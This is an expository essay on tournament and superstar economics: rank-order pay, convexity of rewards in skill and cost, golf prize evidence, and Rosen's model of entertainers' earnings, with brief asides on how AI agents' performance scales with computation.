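# Tournaments, superstar markets and large rewards for small differences in skill

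## How skill is turned into reward

In many jobs, someone who produces one per cent more earns about one per cent more. In other occupations and markets, small differences in performance lead to much larger differences in earnings. A golfer who needs one stroke fewer over a four-day tournament, or a trading firm whose order arrives a few microseconds before a rival's, can earn far more than the competitor just behind. Economists have studied such cases for decades, mostly to explain why people's earnings differ so much. The same reasoning applies to AI systems that trade, forecast or bargain for their users.

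Pay varies far more than measurable ability. Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, gave the example of a vice-president whose salary may triple on the day he is promoted to president, though his skills have not changed. They proposed that such pay works as a prize in a rank-order tournament, a contest that rewards finishing position regardless of the margin. Clement (2002), in *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*, recounts Rosen's observation that first-rank comedians and classical musicians earn much more than second-rank ones, although most of the audience would struggle to hear more than minor differences. Rosen explained this by the superstar effect, in which earnings rise more than in proportion to talent when the best seller can serve a very large market.

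In his *Principles of Economics*, Alfred Marshall attributed the incomes of top earners partly to better communications, which let one able person direct or serve far more people than before. In the 1950s Jan Tinbergen introduced assignment models, in which the ablest people go to the largest operations and this matching determines pay. According to Autor (2026), in *Superstars and Mediocrities*, Michael Sattinger showed in the 1970s that such matching can make earnings far more skewed than ability. The two papers that shaped the later debate both came out in 1981: the tournament paper, which had circulated since 1979, and Rosen's "The Economics of Superstars". Robert Frank and Philip Cook introduced the subject to general readers in 1995 with *The Winner-Take-All Society*, which argued that the reward structures of sport and entertainment had spread to much of the economy. Economists still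 disagree about the basic facts. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, wrote that the field had not agreed on how talent and success are related.

### From thinking to reward

Better thinking improves a contestant's performance, performance determines its rank or market share, and that rank or share determines its reward. A person's performance also depends on talent, practice and effort, while an AI agent's improves mostly with a better model or more computation.

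Returns rise at a link (economists say the relation is convex) when each further unit put in adds more than the unit before. They fall (the relation is concave) when each further unit adds less. The returns to cognition, meaning the extra reward an agent gets from a further improvement in its thinking, depend on the whole chain. Suppose performance is a smooth function of thinking, p = h(t), and reward a smooth function of performance, R = f(p). The curvature of reward in thinking is then

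R″(t) = f″(p) · h′(t)² + f′(p) · h″(t).

The first term reflects the curvature of the reward scheme, and the second reflects the curvature of learning or computing. A steep prize list may or may not outweigh diminishing returns to thought, and the sign of one term does not determine the sign of the other.

Recent measurements of AI agents show falling returns at the first link, at least at high scores. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed ten AI models through 71 long research and engineering tasks, and fitted a curve in which each doubling of computation multiplies the ratio of the score to its shortfall from full marks by a constant. If that constant were 1.5, a doubling would lift a score of 50 to 60, but a score of 90 only to about 93. Each doubling also costs twice as much as the last, so returns to a dollar of computation begin to fall sooner than returns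 to a doubling. In the study, average scores rose from 38.3 to 44.9 out of 100 while running time rose by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Over the same period, the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83 to 48 per cent.

In a contest where most competitors have stalled, the few that still improve can overtake them even if the average barely moves. Zheng and colleagues found that in formal mathematics, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 began with similar scores, but their scores diverged as the computation went on.

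The picture changes if one counts something else as performance. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, considered an agent that must complete a long series of steps, gets each one right with probability p, and fails outright at the first mistake. Its chance of finishing t steps is p multiplied by itself t times. The length of task that it completes with probability s is therefore

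H = ln s / ln p.

With 90 per cent accuracy per step, there is an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99 per cent, the length rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent to 693. The second improvement is less than one percentage point but adds over 600 steps, compared with about 62 from the first improvement of nine points. Task length can therefore grow faster even as gains in accuracy shrink.

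The formula assumes steady accuracy and no self-correction, but accuracy did not stay steady for every model in the experiments. Sinha and colleagues gave models a plan and all the facts they needed, and asked them only to look up numbers and keep a running total. Accuracy on each turn fell as a model's own errors built up in the transcript, except in models that reason at length before answering. Larger models kept going for many more turns than small ones, even when the small ones were nearly perfect on the first turn. Sinha and colleagues suggest that customers might pay in proportion to task length, because employers often pay people for their time.

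Lazear and Rosen treat every pay scheme as a way of transforming the distribution of output into a distribution of earnings. Piece rates pay in proportion to output. In an example from Frank and Cook's *Winner-Take-All Society*, a worker who assembles 101 widgets gets one per cent more than a worker who assembles 100. A two-person tournament turns the same continuous range of output into just two payments. Frank (2007), in *Falling Behind*, contrasts a farmer, whose income depends on how much wheat he grows, with a software developer, whose income depends largely on where her program ranks. The position a person holds also matters, since a slightly better salesperson adds little in a children's shoe shop but a great deal when selling securities to the largest pension funds.

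### Rank, skill and cost

The claim that a market has rising returns can mean three things, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for the others.

Large rewards for small differences in skill may mean that reward is convex in rank, so that each step up the ranking adds more pay than the step below it. Suppose the first four places win prizes of 100, 50, 25 and 12. The prize spread, which is the difference in pay between one place and the next, is 13 from fourth to third, 25 from third to second and 50 from second to first. Anyone can calculate these spreads from a published prize list without knowing how good the contestants are.

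The claim that reward is convex in skill is stronger, since supporting it requires a measure of skill and a record of how far apart the contestants are. It is also easy to confuse with the claim that small differences in skill bring large differences in earnings. Perri (2012) distinguishes the two in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* and argues that earnings in a market may be convex in quality without such large differences in earnings. For example, if earnings are proportional to the square of quality, each equal increase in quality adds more to earnings than the last, but a seller who is one per cent better earns only about two per cent more.

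A separate claim, that reward is convex in the cost of acquiring skill, is the one that matters to a contestant deciding whether to train for another year or buy more computing power. Each further gain in skill usually costs more than the last. Lazear and Rosen assume this in their model, and *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning* (2022) cites the classic finding that practice at a task of constant difficulty yields less and less. Suppose reward is the square of skill and cost is its cube. Going from one unit of skill to two adds 3 to the reward and 7 to the cost, or 0.43 of reward per unit of cost. Going from three units to four adds 7 to the reward and 37 to the cost, or 0.19 per unit. Returns to skill rise in this example, but returns to spending fall.

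Unlike strokes, managerial talent has no natural unit. The economist Marko Terviö, whose assignment model Autor presents, pointed out that its measures of ability are "essentially ordinal", so one can rescale ability in any way that keeps the order, adjust the production function to match, and change nothing of substance. Whether pay is convex in ability therefore depends on the scale, which has to be chosen on other grounds. Sinha's steps illustrate the same problem, since accuracy per step and length of task are two scales for one improvement and lead to opposite conclusions. Comparing reward with cost avoids this problem because both are sums of money, and the relation between money spent and money earned stays the same however one rescales skill.

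### The spacing of rivals

Even with an agreed scale and a known prize list, the value of an improvement depends on the other contestants' scores. In a contest with the same prizes of 100, 50, 25 and 12, three rivals score 89, 88 and 80. A fourth contestant who improves from 87.5 to 89.5 moves from third to first and collects 100 instead of 25. The same two-point improvement from 77 to 79 would leave her fourth, and even a six-point improvement from 81 to 87 would leave her third, so neither would increase her prize.

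With the same prizes, returns to skill can also fall. If the rivals are at 90, 62 and 60, a contestant who improves from 59 to 63 moves from fourth to second, and her prize rises by 38, or 9.5 a point. To win she must reach, say, 91, and those 28 extra points raise her prize by another 50, or less than 2 a point.

Francis Galton worked out in 1902 how the performances of the top contestants are typically spaced. Lazear and Rosen report his result that, if performances follow a normal distribution, the winner's expected lead over third place is about three times the runner-up's, whatever the size of the field. The gap between first and second is therefore about twice the gap between second and third, on average. Galton proposed dividing a purse between the first two places in that three-to-one ratio, which Lazear and Rosen note roughly agrees with prizes in tennis and horse racing. The ratio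 also fits the prizes above, where first place pays 75 more than third and second place pays 25 more than third. So in a typical field of this kind, even if prizes look very steep by rank, they rise by about the same amount for each unit of performance across the top three places.

Scores depend partly on luck, so reward rises gradually with skill instead of jumping at each rival's exact score. The contestant who improves from 77 to 79 has a somewhat better chance of beating the rival on 80, and the one who reaches 89.5 will sometimes lose anyway. Reward rises fastest where rivals' scores are close together and barely rises where there is nobody close to overtake. Frank has argued that minor random events easily decide such contests, and that luck matters more as the stakes grow.

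### Private and total gain

The contestant who rose from third to first gained 75, while the one who had been first lost 50 and the one who had been second lost 25, so the total prize money did not change. Rank is zero-sum because nobody can rise a place unless someone else falls. If all four contestants had improved by two points, their order would not have changed, and each would have received the same prize as before despite the effort of improving.

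In *Winner-Take-All Markets*, Frank and Cook (2013) regard contestants' costly investments in winning high rank as the main source of waste in such markets, because these investments cancel one another out. They compare remedies such as steroid bans to arms control, and conclude that much of the rivalry for top prizes is "both costly and unproductive".

How far that holds depends on whether anyone values the performance itself, apart from the ranking. When a tax program improves, its users benefit even if it only takes customers from another program. Their benefit may still be small compared with the developer's reward. Frank suggests that TurboTax may have been only slightly better than its nearest rivals, while Intuit's rewards were enormously greater than theirs. Most of that difference presumably came from sales taken from those rivals.

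Fixed prizes need not cause waste, however, if employers compete over how large to make them. In the basic version of Lazear and Rosen's model, equally able workers add to real output when they invest in skill. If a firm's prize spread is too wide, its workers invest too much, and a competitor can attract them with a narrower one. The spread settles where the cost of a little more skill equals the value of what it produces, so the private incentive matches the total gain. Assignment models produce a similar balance through a different mechanism. A manager who becomes more able moves to a larger firm and pushes others down to smaller ones, so the extra output at her new firm overstates what she has added. But when Autor works through the case of the most able person dropping to the bottom of the ranking, that person's pay falls by exactly as much as everyone's combined output.

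The tournament result depends on contestants having equal ability. When ability differs and employers cannot tell who is stronger, Lazear and Rosen find that weaker workers try to enter contests meant for stronger ones, and that no set of prizes sorts them properly. They also find that the resulting mixed contests lead people to invest the wrong amount in skill. Firms then use credentials and other screening to decide who may compete.

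## Pay by finishing position in professional golf

Professional golf comes close to a pure rank-order tournament. On the PGA Tour, the main men's circuit in the United States, a typical tournament lasts four rounds. Officials cut half the field after the second round, and the remaining players win prizes based on their rank after the fourth. Records show each player's strokes and prize money, so economists can compare performance and reward directly.

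In 1984, the winner of a professional golf tournament took 18 per cent of the total prize money, the runner-up 10.8 per cent and the third-placed player 6.8 per cent, according to Ehrenberg and Bognanno's *Do Tournaments Have Incentive Effects?* (1990). The player in 22nd place took 1.1 per cent and the player in 23rd took 1.0 per cent. These shares hardly varied between tournaments, although the total did. With a purse of $400,000, the most common size in their sample, moving from second to first was worth $28,800 and moving from 23rd to 22nd was worth $400, though either move might take only a single stroke.

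### Skill, luck and effort in a two-player contest

The tournament model of Lazear and Rosen has two contestants, j and k. Each one's output is the sum of skill and luck:

q = μ + ε.

Here μ is the contestant's average output, which she chooses in advance through training or effort. C(μ) is her cost of producing that output, and each additional unit costs more than the last. ε is luck, which averages zero and which nobody controls. In golf, q could be the number of strokes a player finishes under par, so that a higher q is better.

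Contestant j wins if μⱼ + εⱼ is greater than μₖ + εₖ. Rearranged, this means that her lead in skill, μⱼ − μₖ, must be greater than εₖ − εⱼ, the amount by which her rival is luckier. Let G(x) be the probability that this difference in luck is less than x. Her chance of winning is then

P = G(μⱼ − μₖ).

This is the win curve, the chance of winning as a function of the skill gap. If the winner receives W₁, the loser W₂, and S is the spread between them, contestant j can expect

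W₂ + S · G(μⱼ − μₖ) − C(μⱼ).

A little more skill raises her chance of winning by the slope of the win curve at the current gap, written g. She goes on improving until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

C′(μⱼ) = S · g(μⱼ − μₖ).

Two contestants with the same costs choose the same skill, so the gap between them is zero and the condition becomes

C′(μ) = S · g(0).

Effort depends on the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes and on how much a small advantage changes the odds of winning. Adding $10,000 to both prizes would attract more entrants but would not make anyone try harder.

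In this basic case the two contestants are equally skilled, so luck alone determines who wins. The winner still earns more than the loser by the whole spread, so pay can differ greatly without any difference in skill.

For a given prize spread, contestants try less hard when luck matters more. If luck follows a normal distribution and the difference in luck has standard deviation s, then g(0) is about 0.4/s. When s is 4 strokes, each stroke of a small edge over an equal rival raises a contestant's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. When s is 8 strokes, each stroke adds only about 5 points, so the organiser must double the spread to get the same effort. Lazear and Rosen conclude that prizes should be closer together in occupations where chance matters less.

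Contests also need some luck to work. If luck has very little effect on the result, a contestant who is slightly behind gains a great deal by moving slightly ahead, and her rival then has the same reason to overtake her. This continues until one of them would do better to give up, so the two never settle on a stable level of effort.

### How luck governs the reward for a skill gap

Suppose one player is better than the other by d strokes. Her expected prize is W₂ + S · G(d), and her rival's is W₂ + S · (1 − G(d)). The difference is

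(2G(d) − 1) · S.

The first factor is the share of the prize spread that a skill gap of d is worth on average. The table gives this share for a gap of two strokes, assuming luck is normally distributed.

| Standard deviation of the difference in luck | Better player's chance of winning | Gap in expected prizes, as a share of the spread | Chance added by the first stroke of advantage | Chance added by the third stroke |
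|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 strokes | 60% | 20% | 5.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 4 strokes | 69% | 38% | 9.9 points | 8.2 points |
| 1 stroke | 98% | 95% | 34.1 points | 2.1 points |

The same two-stroke advantage earns nearly five times as much when luck is small as when it is large. A contest with little luck is highly decisive, meaning that a given advantage largely determines who wins. But the better player also has little reason to improve further, because she already wins almost every time. In the bottom row, the first stroke of advantage is worth about sixteen times as much as the third.

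A standard deviation of 8 fits a four-round tournament in which each player's score varies by about 2.8 strokes from round to round. The two-stroke gap would then be half a stroke a round. Playing more rounds helps the better player, because the skill gap grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. The better player's advantage in expected prizes would be 10 per cent of the spread over one round and 20 per cent over four. If one prize depended on total scores over sixteen tournaments, the advantage would be 68 per cent. Since the Tour pays out after each tournament, the average advantage stays at 20 per cent of each spread, however many tournaments they play.

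With two players, a small improvement in skill raises the chance of winning most when they are equal. With the same standard deviation of 8, a player who is eight strokes worse than her opponent wins 16 per cent of the time. She wins 50 per cent of the time if she catches up and 84 per cent if she gets eight strokes ahead. Another eight strokes add only 14 percentage points. The gain from each extra stroke therefore grows until she is level with her opponent and shrinks after that.

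In a large field the curve is steepest at a much larger advantage in skill, because the winner has to beat everybody. Suppose a golfer faces 75 equally good rivals, with the same luck as before. If she is no better than they are, she wins about 1 per cent of the time. An average advantage of 4 strokes raises this to 6 per cent, 8 strokes to 18, 12 strokes to 40, 16 strokes to 65 and 20 strokes to 85. Each extra four strokes adds more than the last until her chance of winning approaches one half, so even a player who is clearly the best in the field can face rising returns to skill.

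Evidence from the Tour also indicates that winning usually takes a good deal of luck. In *What It Takes*, Connolly and Rendleman analysed more than 130,000 rounds from 2003 to 2009. They estimated that only Tiger Woods could have won a tournament by playing his normal game, and even he generally needed some luck. In 2000, his best season, his average play would have placed him fourth or better in every tournament he entered, according to *How Dominant and Intimidating is Tiger Woods* (2008).

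### Reasons to pay by rank

A firm that could measure output cheaply might pay workers for their output, but Lazear and Rosen argue that observing rank often costs less. Firms can count a salesman's sales, and typically pay him by the piece. Finding out what profits each candidate for chief executive would bring would be very expensive, so firms compare the candidates' performance in lower posts and promote the best.

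Golf scores are as easy to count as sales, so this argument does not explain golf's prizes. A better explanation is that a ranking removes whatever affects all players equally, and they all face the same course and much the same weather. Ehrenberg and Bognanno estimate that each day of bad weather in a tournament adds over two strokes to a player's score. If the Tour paid for low scores, everyone's income would fall in a windy week.

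Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, worked out when that advantage makes a tournament better than individual contracts. They assume that workers dislike risk and that the employer sees only output, which depends on effort, individual luck and a shock common to everyone, such as local conditions in a sales region that head office cannot observe. Without a common shock, individual contracts are better, because in a tournament rivals' luck only adds noise to a worker's pay. If the common shock varies enough, the tournament is better. With enough workers, it does as well as a scheme run by an employer who can see the shock, because a worker's rank in a large group is an almost exact measure of her performance apart from the shock.

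People who dislike risk may still prefer a contest to piece rates, or the reverse. Lazear and Rosen calculated an example in which workers have the same tastes but different amounts of other income. When luck played a moderate part, workers with 100 units of other income preferred the contest, while those with 25 preferred piece rates. The poorer workers minded more about losing, which would happen half the time.

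Spectators' enjoyment of a close finish does not by itself explain why golf pays by rank. Lazear and Rosen point out that although racegoers care about the winner's speed and the closeness of the finish, a track could pay owners by speed instead of by place, and the horses would still run fast.

### Why first prize is so large

In *Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments* (1986), Rosen examined the size of the top prize. In a knockout tournament, a player who wins an early match gains a chance at every prize still to come, and the value of that chance gives her a reason to try. This value shrinks with each round, and the winner of the final has no further match to play. The prize for winning the final must therefore be large enough to replace the incentive that later rounds gave her in earlier matches.

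A knockout with eight equally good players shows the size of the effect, if one ignores the cost of effort. Suppose first-round losers get nothing, losing semi-finalists get 100, the runner-up gets 200 and the champion gets 300. Winning the final is worth 100 more than losing it. A place in the final is worth 250, the average of its two prizes, so winning a semi-final is worth 150 more than losing it. By the same reasoning, winning a first-round match is worth 175 more than losing it. When prizes rise in equal steps, players therefore have the least reason to try in the final.

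Raising the champion's prize to 400 makes winning worth 200 more than losing in every match, including the final. A place in the semi-finals is worth 200, and a first-round loser gets nothing. A place in the final is worth 300, and a losing semi-finalist gets 100. To keep the stakes equal, the last step in the prize list has to be twice as large as each earlier one, even though every player has the same ability. In this simple case, the same is true with more rounds.

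In the Tour's tournaments, scores carry over from round to round and players who survive the cut all compete on one leaderboard, so they are not knockouts in this sense. Still, in the 1984 prize list, moving from second place to first was worth 7.2 per cent of the purse, 1.8 times the 4.0 per cent for moving from third to second.

First place paid 11.2 percentage points more than third, and second place paid 4.0 more than third. The ratio of these two gaps, 2.8, is close to Galton's three to one, so on average prize money near the top rises roughly in line with performance. Lower down, a stroke is worth much less. If 75 finishers have normally distributed scores, a given improvement earns roughly seven times as much near first place as around 22nd. Prize money is therefore convex in performance across the whole field, but hardly so among the first three places.

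### Do larger prizes lower scores?

The tournament model predicts that golfers will play better for larger prizes. Ehrenberg and Bognanno tested this with data from 39 tournaments in the 1984 season, using players among the year's top 160 money winners. They compared scores in tournaments with larger and smaller total prizes, controlling for the difficulty of the course, the weather, the player's average score and the quality of the field. An additional $100,000 in total prize money was associated with scores about 1.1 strokes lower over the four rounds.

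Almost all of the effect of prize money on scores came in the later rounds. It made no clear difference in the first two, even among established players. Ehrenberg and Bognanno suggest that players find it harder to concentrate as they tire, so extra effort matters more towards the end. They also mention that a larger field may weaken each player's response to the prizes, and the cut removes half the field after the second round.

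In their second test, Ehrenberg and Bognanno studied only the final round. A golfer who has scored 72 in each of the first three rounds may be third in one tournament and twentieth in another, depending on how his rivals have played. He has more to gain from a good last round when he is third. Ehrenberg and Bognanno measured what each player would gain by rising a place or lose by falling one, and what he would gain by improving on his rivals by one, two or three strokes. On most of these measures, a player whose potential gain was one standard deviation above average scored 1.0 to 1.7 strokes lower in the last round.

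This second result held only for players whose earlier victories guaranteed them entry to tournaments in both 1984 and 1985. The others had to keep their place on the Tour, most of them by finishing among the year's top 125 money winners. A good round could bring them future income that the prize list did not include, so the prizes were a poorer measure of what they stood to gain.

The evidence is weaker than the number of scores suggests, because all the players in a tournament share its course and weather. The richer tournaments could also have been easier for reasons that Ehrenberg and Bognanno did not measure. When they used only the average score for each tournament, the estimated effect was the same size but fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. When they allowed for shocks shared by everyone in a tournament, the effect remained significant only for players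 with guaranteed entry.

The final-round result also depends on a statistical correction. A player's position before the last round reflects how well he has been playing, so the study replaced the actual figures with predictions based on his record, the course and the purse. Without this correction, many of the estimates changed sign, and larger potential gains went with worse scores. There were good statistical grounds for the correction, but the finding is not visible in the raw scores.

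In a companion study, *The Incentive Effects of Tournaments Revisited* (1990), Ehrenberg and Bognanno found both effects again on the 1987 European tour. Orszag re-examined the question in *A new look at incentive effects and golf tournaments* (1994), and Melton and Zorn described the PGA Tour results as conflicting in *An empirical test of tournament theory* (2000). To avoid the distortion that comes from studying only players who survive a cut, Melton and Zorn studied the Senior PGA Tour, which has no cut. They found that larger prizes influenced performance there.

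Prizes can also reduce effort once a player has secured what he wants. In 1987 the PGA Tour created the Tour Championship, a season-ending event for the top 30 money winners that pays every player. A study described by NC State University covered seasons before and after the change. Players who did well early had a reason to keep playing hard until they were sure of a place. They could then be tempted to ease off, because a few more strokes would have made little difference to their position on the season's money list, and their scores went up.

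### Playing against a much stronger rival

The win curve also predicts that when one golfer is far better than the other, both should try less hard. In the two-player model with a standard deviation of 8 strokes, the curve is 61 per cent as steep at a gap of 8 strokes as it is at parity, so extra effort raises each player's chance of winning by less.

Joel Waldfogel reported in Slate that Tiger Woods averaged between 10 and 14 strokes under par in tournaments between 1999 and 2006. The top 125 money winners, who qualified automatically, averaged 3 to 6 under, and the players who had to qualify for each tournament averaged 1 to 4 under.

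In *Quitters Never Win*, Brown (2011) compared golfers' scores in tournaments Woods entered with their scores in tournaments he missed. When he played, they scored about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round and 0.8 strokes worse over the whole tournament. In an earlier draft, whose abstract appeared in The Sports Economist's *The Superstar Effect*, Brown found the 0.8-stroke difference among higher-skill players and none among lower-skill ones. The difference grew when Woods was on a winning streak and disappeared during his slumps. She found no sign that his rivals scored worse because they took more risks.

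Brown and her critics call this a superstar effect, although it concerns rivals' effort rather than the size of a star's market. Brown estimates in *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011) that Woods would have won $48.4 million between 1999 and 2006, instead of $54.5 million, if his rivals had played as well as usual. Even on her figures, about nine-tenths of his prize money did not come from discouraging his rivals.

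*Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* (Babington, Goerg and Kitchens, 2017) summarises the objections that Connolly and Rendleman raised in 2014. They found that Brown's result did not hold when they changed the sample, added tournaments missing from her data, or calculated the margin of error in a way that allows for unobserved conditions shared by all the players in a tournament. Brown had written that different ways of grouping the data gave similar results.

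Babington and colleagues repeated Brown's analysis and extended it to women's golf with Annika Sörenstam, men's alpine skiing with Hermann Maier and women's alpine skiing with Lindsey Vonn. Their estimates for men's golf were close to Brown's, but they could not rule out that Woods had no effect on highly ranked rivals. They also found no reliable evidence that stars discouraged their rivals in the other three sports. They found weak evidence that lower-ranked women skiers did better when they raced against a star.

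Studies of the golfers who played alongside Woods conflict as well. According to *How Dominant and Intimidating is Tiger Woods*, players paired with him between 1998 and 2001 scored 0.462 strokes a round worse than normal, while the effect on the rest of the field was small. Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo, whose work Babington and colleagues discuss, used the Tour's nearly random pairings and found no evidence that playing with Woods made anyone play worse. If his partners did play worse, nerves or the crowds may have been as much the cause as a decision to try less hard, since everyone in the tournament faced the same reduced chance of winning.

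Prizes for lower places give golfers a reason to keep trying even when they have little hope of winning. Babington and colleagues recall an example from the economists Szymanski and Valletti, who would make no effort in a race against the sprinter Usain Bolt if there were only one prize, but would compete with each other for a second. If Woods were certain to win a tournament with the 1984 prize shares, the others would still be competing for the second prize of 10.8 per cent of the purse. The gap between the prizes for the best and second best of them would shrink from 7.2 per cent of the purse to 4.0 per cent, so they would have less incentive to try, but still some.

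In theory, the effect of a strong contestant depends on the number of competitors. In a model that Babington and colleagues take from Stein, making one of two contestants stronger always reduces effort, but with more than two, the others reduce their effort only if the strong contestant is much better than they are. This could explain why economists might find discouragement in some contests and not in others, but it also makes the theory harder to refute.

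Evidence for the theory from experiments and other contests is also mixed. Ehrenberg and Bognanno describe a laboratory study by Bull, Schotter and Weigelt in which 225 paid undergraduates competed in tournaments. Students for whom the experimenters had made effort more costly tried harder than the theory predicted, even though this disadvantage should have discouraged them.

Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti found that star programmers discouraged less skilled ones in programming contests, as Babington and colleagues report. The programming study also fits a broader theoretical result that adding competitors can raise or lower a contestant's effort, depending on her own ability. Brown, by contrast, found the discouraging effect among the stronger golfers, possibly because weaker golfers had little chance of winning with or without Woods and were competing for places that he did not affect much.

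### From strokes to earnings

How hard a golfer tries is a separate question from how much her skill is rewarded. Brown, like Ehrenberg and Bognanno, studied how the same golfers play when the prizes or the rivals change. Even if prizes had no effect on effort, the winner would still receive 18 per cent of the purse, and a golfer with a lasting advantage would still win more often.

Golf shows that pay by rank can create large differences in income. In 2005 Vijay Singh earned 75 per cent as much as Tiger Woods, and Phil Mickelson 53 per cent, according to Babington and colleagues. Woods's prize money that year equalled the combined total of 94 other players who won money on the Tour, presumably the lowest earners.

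Woods's advantage in skill was small as a share of his total score but large compared with the luck in a tournament. Over four rounds he was about seven or eight strokes better than the players who qualified automatically, which is less than 3 per cent of the 280 or so strokes that a tournament takes. That percentage understates his lead, because no professional could come anywhere near zero strokes. With a standard deviation of 8 strokes, the lead would have let him beat a typical qualified player more than 80 per cent of the time.

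The players below Woods are a better example of small differences. Those who qualified automatically were on average about two strokes better than those who did not, the same gap as in the table above. In a single contest between two such players with luck of 8 strokes, the advantage would be worth only 20 per cent of the prize spread on average. The result of one tournament therefore exaggerates how much the Tour pays for skill. Income over many seasons is a closer measure.

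The reward for finishing first is also larger than the prize money. In 1984 a golfer who had won a Tour event the year before could enter any tournament he liked for two seasons, which gave him more chances to earn prize money. Victories in major tournaments brought valuable endorsements.

The studies of effort also leave much of the original theory untested. Lazear and Rosen wrote about skills that people acquire before they compete, over a whole career. Ehrenberg and Bognanno studied concentration within one season and note that their results do not show how growing prizes affect who becomes a professional golfer or how much players practise.

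## Entertainers, large audiences and luck

Golf tournament organisers announce in advance what each finishing position will pay. Singers, actors and novelists have no such prize list, and their incomes depend on how many people buy their work and at what price. If small differences in their talent lead to large differences in pay, the market must produce that effect. Rosen explained how it could in "The Economics of Superstars" (1981).

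### Rosen's two ingredients

Rosen's explanation starts with consumers who will not accept a larger quantity of mediocre work in place of something excellent. In the American Economic Association's *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023), the economist Felix Koenig says that listening to two mediocre comedians is much less rewarding than seeing one good show. If two mediocre workers could together replace a very good one, the very good one could earn no more than the two combined.

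Superstar markets also require a technology that lets one performer serve many people at little extra cost. Adler writes that singers and actors at every level of talent could once find an audience, because even the best could perform for only a limited number of people. Recordings and films let everyone choose the best. Live performance falls between these two cases, because a singer can play to a larger crowd, but each listener then has a slightly worse experience. Perri recalls Rosen's remark that a concert is better in a hall of moderate size than in Yankee Stadium.

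### How a 5 per cent advantage grows

Suppose a performer of quality q plays to m people and charges each of them pq, where p is the market price of one unit of quality. A performance that is 5 per cent better therefore sells for 5 per cent more. Serving m people costs her c·mᵏ/k, where k is greater than 1 and measures how fast her costs rise as the audience grows. Her profit is

p · q · m − c · mᵏ / k.

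She keeps adding seats until the last listener costs as much as he pays, which happens when pq = c·mᵏ⁻¹. Her audience is then

m = (pq / c)^(1/(k−1)),

and her profit works out at (1 − 1/k) · p · q · m. Quality enters this expression twice, once through the price and once through the size of the audience, so profit is proportional to

q^(k/(k−1)).

The table compares a performer with a rival who is 5 per cent worse and faces the same costs.

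| k | Cost of serving twice as many people | Better performer's audience | Better performer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as much | 5% larger | 10% higher |
| 1.1 | 2.14 times as much | 63% larger | 71% higher |
| 1.02 | 2.03 times as much | about 11 times as large | about 12 times as high |

In every row she charges each listener only 5 per cent more than her rival. The rest of her advantage comes from the size of her audience, which grows enormously once it costs little more to serve each additional person. k is close to 1 for recordings, broadcasts and anything else that can be copied, including AI systems.

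Scheuer and Werning (2015) write in *The Taxation of Superstars* that someone barely 5 per cent more productive than another person may in principle earn ten times as much. They are referring to an assignment model, but the example above gives the same result when k is about 1.02.

This example uses only the second of Rosen's ingredients. Because price is proportional to quality, a listener gets the same value for money from a good performer as from a mediocre one at half the price, and would accept two hours of the mediocre performer in place of one hour of the good one. Perri modeled a whole market on this assumption in 2012. In *Substitution and superstars* (Perri, 2014), he argues that Rosen's own model doesn't require imperfect substitutes either, because more talented people produce more, and this alone makes total earnings convex in talent.

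Poor substitution still makes rewards steeper, because it raises the price of the better performance. If listeners would pay 10 per cent more for a show that was 5 per cent better, profit at k = 2 would rise by 21 per cent instead of 10. But a better show may also cost more to stage, which makes rewards less steep. Perri finds that profit is still convex in quality as long as cost rises less than proportionally with quality. If cost rises with the square root of quality, for example, a 5 per cent advantage in quality at k = 2 raises profit by about 8 per cent.

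A concentrated market doesn't prove that skill gaps are small, because large gaps can also produce one. Perri cites Alan Krueger's finding that the top 5 per cent of artists took 62 per cent of American concert revenue in 1982. To see whether a competitive market could produce such a figure, Perri set k = 2 and imagined 80 acts, including five stars who were each five times as good as the other acts. The stars made up 6 per cent of the acts and took 62.5 per cent of the revenue, almost exactly Krueger's figure.

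By 2003 the top 5 per cent of performers took 84 per cent of concert revenue, although performing a song still took as much time and effort as before. Krueger attributed the increase in their share to changes in pricing as concerts and recorded music came to depend less on each other. Earnings have also become more unequal in occupations without a mass audience. Perri cites Frank and Cook's finding that the real earnings of the best-paid American dentists tripled between 1979 and 1989, possibly because patients wanted more cosmetic work.

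### When the runner-up can cut her price

The formula treats the price of a unit of quality as fixed. This is reasonable when each performer serves a small part of the market, but less so at k = 1.02, where a few performers could supply everyone and a rival losing her audience has a strong incentive to charge less.

Suppose copies of an album cost nothing to make, and each of a million listeners wants only one album and would pay up to $10.50 for the best singer's or $10 for the runner-up's. If the best singer charges $5, the runner-up can win every listener by charging $4. The best singer must then cut her price, and the runner-up can undercut her again, going as low as zero. At that price, the runner-up's album leaves each listener $10 better off, and the best singer can match that only by charging 50 cents or less.

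At that price she sells to all million listeners and earns $500,000, while the runner-up earns nothing. Her income is less than 5 per cent of what her album is worth to listeners, and it equals the value she adds over the next best singer. While she stays in front, each further improvement worth one cent to a listener earns her another $10,000. A singer who improves without catching the leader gains nothing. The return to each improvement therefore jumps when a singer takes the lead and is constant after that.

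If the two singers were equally good, the price would fall until it just covered the cost of recording. Adler concludes that in Rosen's model one of several equally talented artists would serve the whole market and be poor. A singer with a very large lead in talent might prefer to charge a high price and sell to only some of the listeners. Adler writes that a star's lead has to be just the right size for her to be both extremely popular and extremely rich.

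The economists Lex Borghans and Loek Groot went further in a 1998 article that Adler discusses. In Adler's simplified version of their argument, one artist's work is worth $1 to each of two consumers, and another's is worth $2. When each artist can serve only one consumer, they charge $1 and $2. When copying becomes free, the better artist can sell to both consumers, but competition forces her price down to $1, so she still earns $2 while the weaker artist earns nothing.

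### The arrival of local television

Rosen's theory was hard to test because economists could not measure talent on a scale that would let them compare its spread with the spread of incomes. Koenig (2023), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, avoided this problem by studying how entertainers' pay changed when television suddenly made large audiences cheaper to reach, which corresponds to lowering k in the example above.

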